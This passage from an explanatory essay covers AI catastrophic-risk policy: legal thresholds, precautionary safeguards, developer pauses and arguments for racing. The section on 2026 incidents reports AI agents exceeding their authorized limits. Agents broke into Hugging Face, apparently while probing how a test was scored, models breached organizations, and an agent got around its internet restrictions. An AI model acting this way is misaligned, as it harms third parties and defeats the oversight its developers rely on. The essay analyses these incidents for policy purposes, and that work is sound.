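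A trigger is only useful if it leaves enough time to act. Going from two weeks of work (about 80 hours) to three months (about 500 hours) takes 2.6 doublings. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, that would take less than a year. A legislature that needs three years to set up a retraining programme would be too late if it started only when the trigger was met. Sarma and colleagues accept this for employment, and want governments to build the programmes in advance and use the trigger only to switch them on.

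Sarma and colleagues also have doubts about triggers that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, and none of these milestones changed policy very much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people then argue about whether a system has crossed them. So they would use their indicators to structure regular reviews, without committing anyone to a particular response. This is flexible, but it gives up the advantage of the asteroid thresholds, which astronomers had agreed on in advance. A government could keep reviewing the risk for a long time without acting.

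### What the laws count as catastrophic

Lawmakers have to define catastrophic risk from AI before they can require anyone to manage it. Their definitions are fairly exact about the size of the harm but much vaguer about its likelihood.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk and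 how they reduce it, but they do not have to state a numerical probability.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the act closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

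The European Union comes closest to requiring a probability. Its AI Act defines systemic risk by the reach of the most capable general-purpose models and the harm they could spread at scale to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm, but they may use words instead of numbers. A developer can therefore describe a harm as "unlikely" with a "high" impact.

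| Text | Harm it covers | How likely the harm has to be |
|---|---|---|
| US act of 2022 | Serious harm to civilization worldwide | No threshold |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable risk" |
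| EU code of practice | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | An estimate, in numbers or words |

Two reviewers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a 0.5% chance is "material". US pathogen policy was ambiguous in the same way when it relied on the word "likely". But the vagueness also lets a legislature pass such a law when its members' estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a thousand.

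The state laws also deal with much smaller harms than the extinction forecasts do. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but not in the tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible can therefore support the law without contradiction. For the same reason, the passage of these laws isn't evidence that extinction is likely.

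In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) suggest that decision-makers focus on the more promising measures that don't need the federal government. They think well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers could fix some shortcomings soon. Both measures would produce evidence about the danger without anyone having to estimate it first.

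### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers instead test models for dangerous capabilities, and if they can't rule one out, they add safeguards as though the model had it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and misuse. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. It called the added protection precautionary and provisional. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

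Neither company claimed that its model probably had the capability, so this rule doesn't repeat the mistake of treating whatever nobody can rule out as likely. Each company had to release its model with or without the safeguards, and decided in advance which error it would rather risk. Safeguards on a harmless model would have meant refusing some biologists' legitimate questions, while releasing a dangerous model without them might have led to deaths.

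The rule still relies on a probability. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 60 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its real success rate were 5%, it would fail all 60 only about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can be fairly confident the rate isn't much higher. But if the rate were 1%, it would fail all 60 about 55% of the time, so the evaluator can't rule out 1%. That may matter, because an attacker who can make 300 attempts at that rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So a developer has to decide what success rate it needs to rule out and how sure it has to be. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether "we cannot rule it out" means 30% or 0.3%.

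OpenAI used the rule for a much more serious threshold in 2026. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's safety rules, is meant to prevent severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capabilities. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The framework calls for safeguards on Critical models even during development, because they could do harm before release.

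On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

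OpenAI strengthened its controls more than three weeks before it announced that the model was Critical. If it had waited for proof, people inside the company would have kept using Astra under the weaker controls. It still released the model, even though Astra had crossed the highest threshold in the framework. Whether the release was reasonable depends on how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model and judged the safeguards itself. Fouchier was in a similar position when he estimated the risk from his own laboratory. OpenAI knows more about Astra than its critics, but it also has the most to gain from releasing it.

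Taking precautions against any risk that can't be ruled out works best when the precautions restrict little useful work. Nobody can rule out that a future AI system will cause extinction, so a government that banned every technology with that possible outcome would have to ban nearly all advanced AI and perhaps much of biology. Safeguards on a single model are easier to justify because the model remains useful for most other work.

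### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, people who worried about losing control of AI relied mostly on theory and laboratory tests. Then developers began to report that their systems had done damage outside the laboratory.

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

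OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got around the limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press attributes it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

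None of these decisions required an estimate of the probability of extinction. The companies had seen particular failures and could pause until they fixed them, much as an airline grounds a type of aircraft after finding a crack in the wing.

The incidents are evidence about some steps in the arguments for catastrophe. They show that current agents sometimes go beyond what people have authorized, that large numbers of them can do so together, and that barriers their developers trusted can fail. Anyone who thought these events very unlikely should now consider them more likely. But the agents did limited damage, and people stopped them. Nobody has shown that the agents sought power for its own sake or could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down.

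How much the incidents should change a person's estimate depends on how surprising they were. Suppose someone thinks a year like 2026 had an 80% chance of happening if developers will eventually lose control of a far more capable system, and a 20% chance if they won't, because companies that test agents on hacking should expect some accidents either way. The incidents should then multiply her odds of loss of control by four, which raises a 1% probability to about 4% and a 20% probability to 50%. Two people who started at 1% and 20% would still disagree after learning from the same incidents.

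She might also choose different likelihoods. The companies found the problems, published reports and stopped work, which is some evidence that people will notice and respond in time. But OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack. Both facts are relevant to the harm factor, but they aren't enough to set its value.

### The case against putting on the brakes

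Developers have paused some of their work, but Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to pause. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy still allowed Anthropic to stop some of its training that summer, but no longer required it to.

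President Trump was blunter, vowing in late September never to "stifle" AI and saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors that no court can enforce.

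A person can oppose slowing AI development, whatever she thinks of the danger, because a delay would mean losing benefits or letting rivals take the lead, as Cowen did in 2023.

The argument about competitors works under some conditions and fails under others. The following numbers are invented. Suppose AGI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe if a careful developer builds it first, and 10% if a careless rival does. At full speed the careful developer has a 70% chance of being first, so the total risk is

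0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5%.

A pause for safety work would halve the careful developer's risk to 2.5%, but would lower its chance of being first to *x*. The total risk is then

*x* × 2.5% + (1 − *x*) × 10% = 10% − 7.5% × *x*,

which is below 6.5% only if *x* is above about 47%. A developer with a comfortable lead should therefore pause, and one that is barely ahead should not. That is roughly the condition in Anthropic's new policy. But if the rival is just as careful, with a risk of 5%, the pause lowers the total risk whatever the value of *x*, as long as it isn't zero. Much of the argument therefore depends on how much worse the rival is, and every developer has a reason to think badly of its rivals.

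The calculation also shows why agreements matter. If both developers pause and each halves its risk, the total risk falls to 3.25% and neither loses its position, so the careful one still has a 70% chance of being first. But each has to trust the other to pause, or be able to check that it has.

RAND has questioned whether caution weakens a country's competitive position. If damaging AI incidents become common, the developers and countries that move first may suffer heavy losses, and those that adopt AI later but manage its risks better could gain more in the long run. This depends on the losses being large enough to matter but small enough to recover from. A more careful company can overtake one that loses a month to a security breach, but human extinction would eliminate both.
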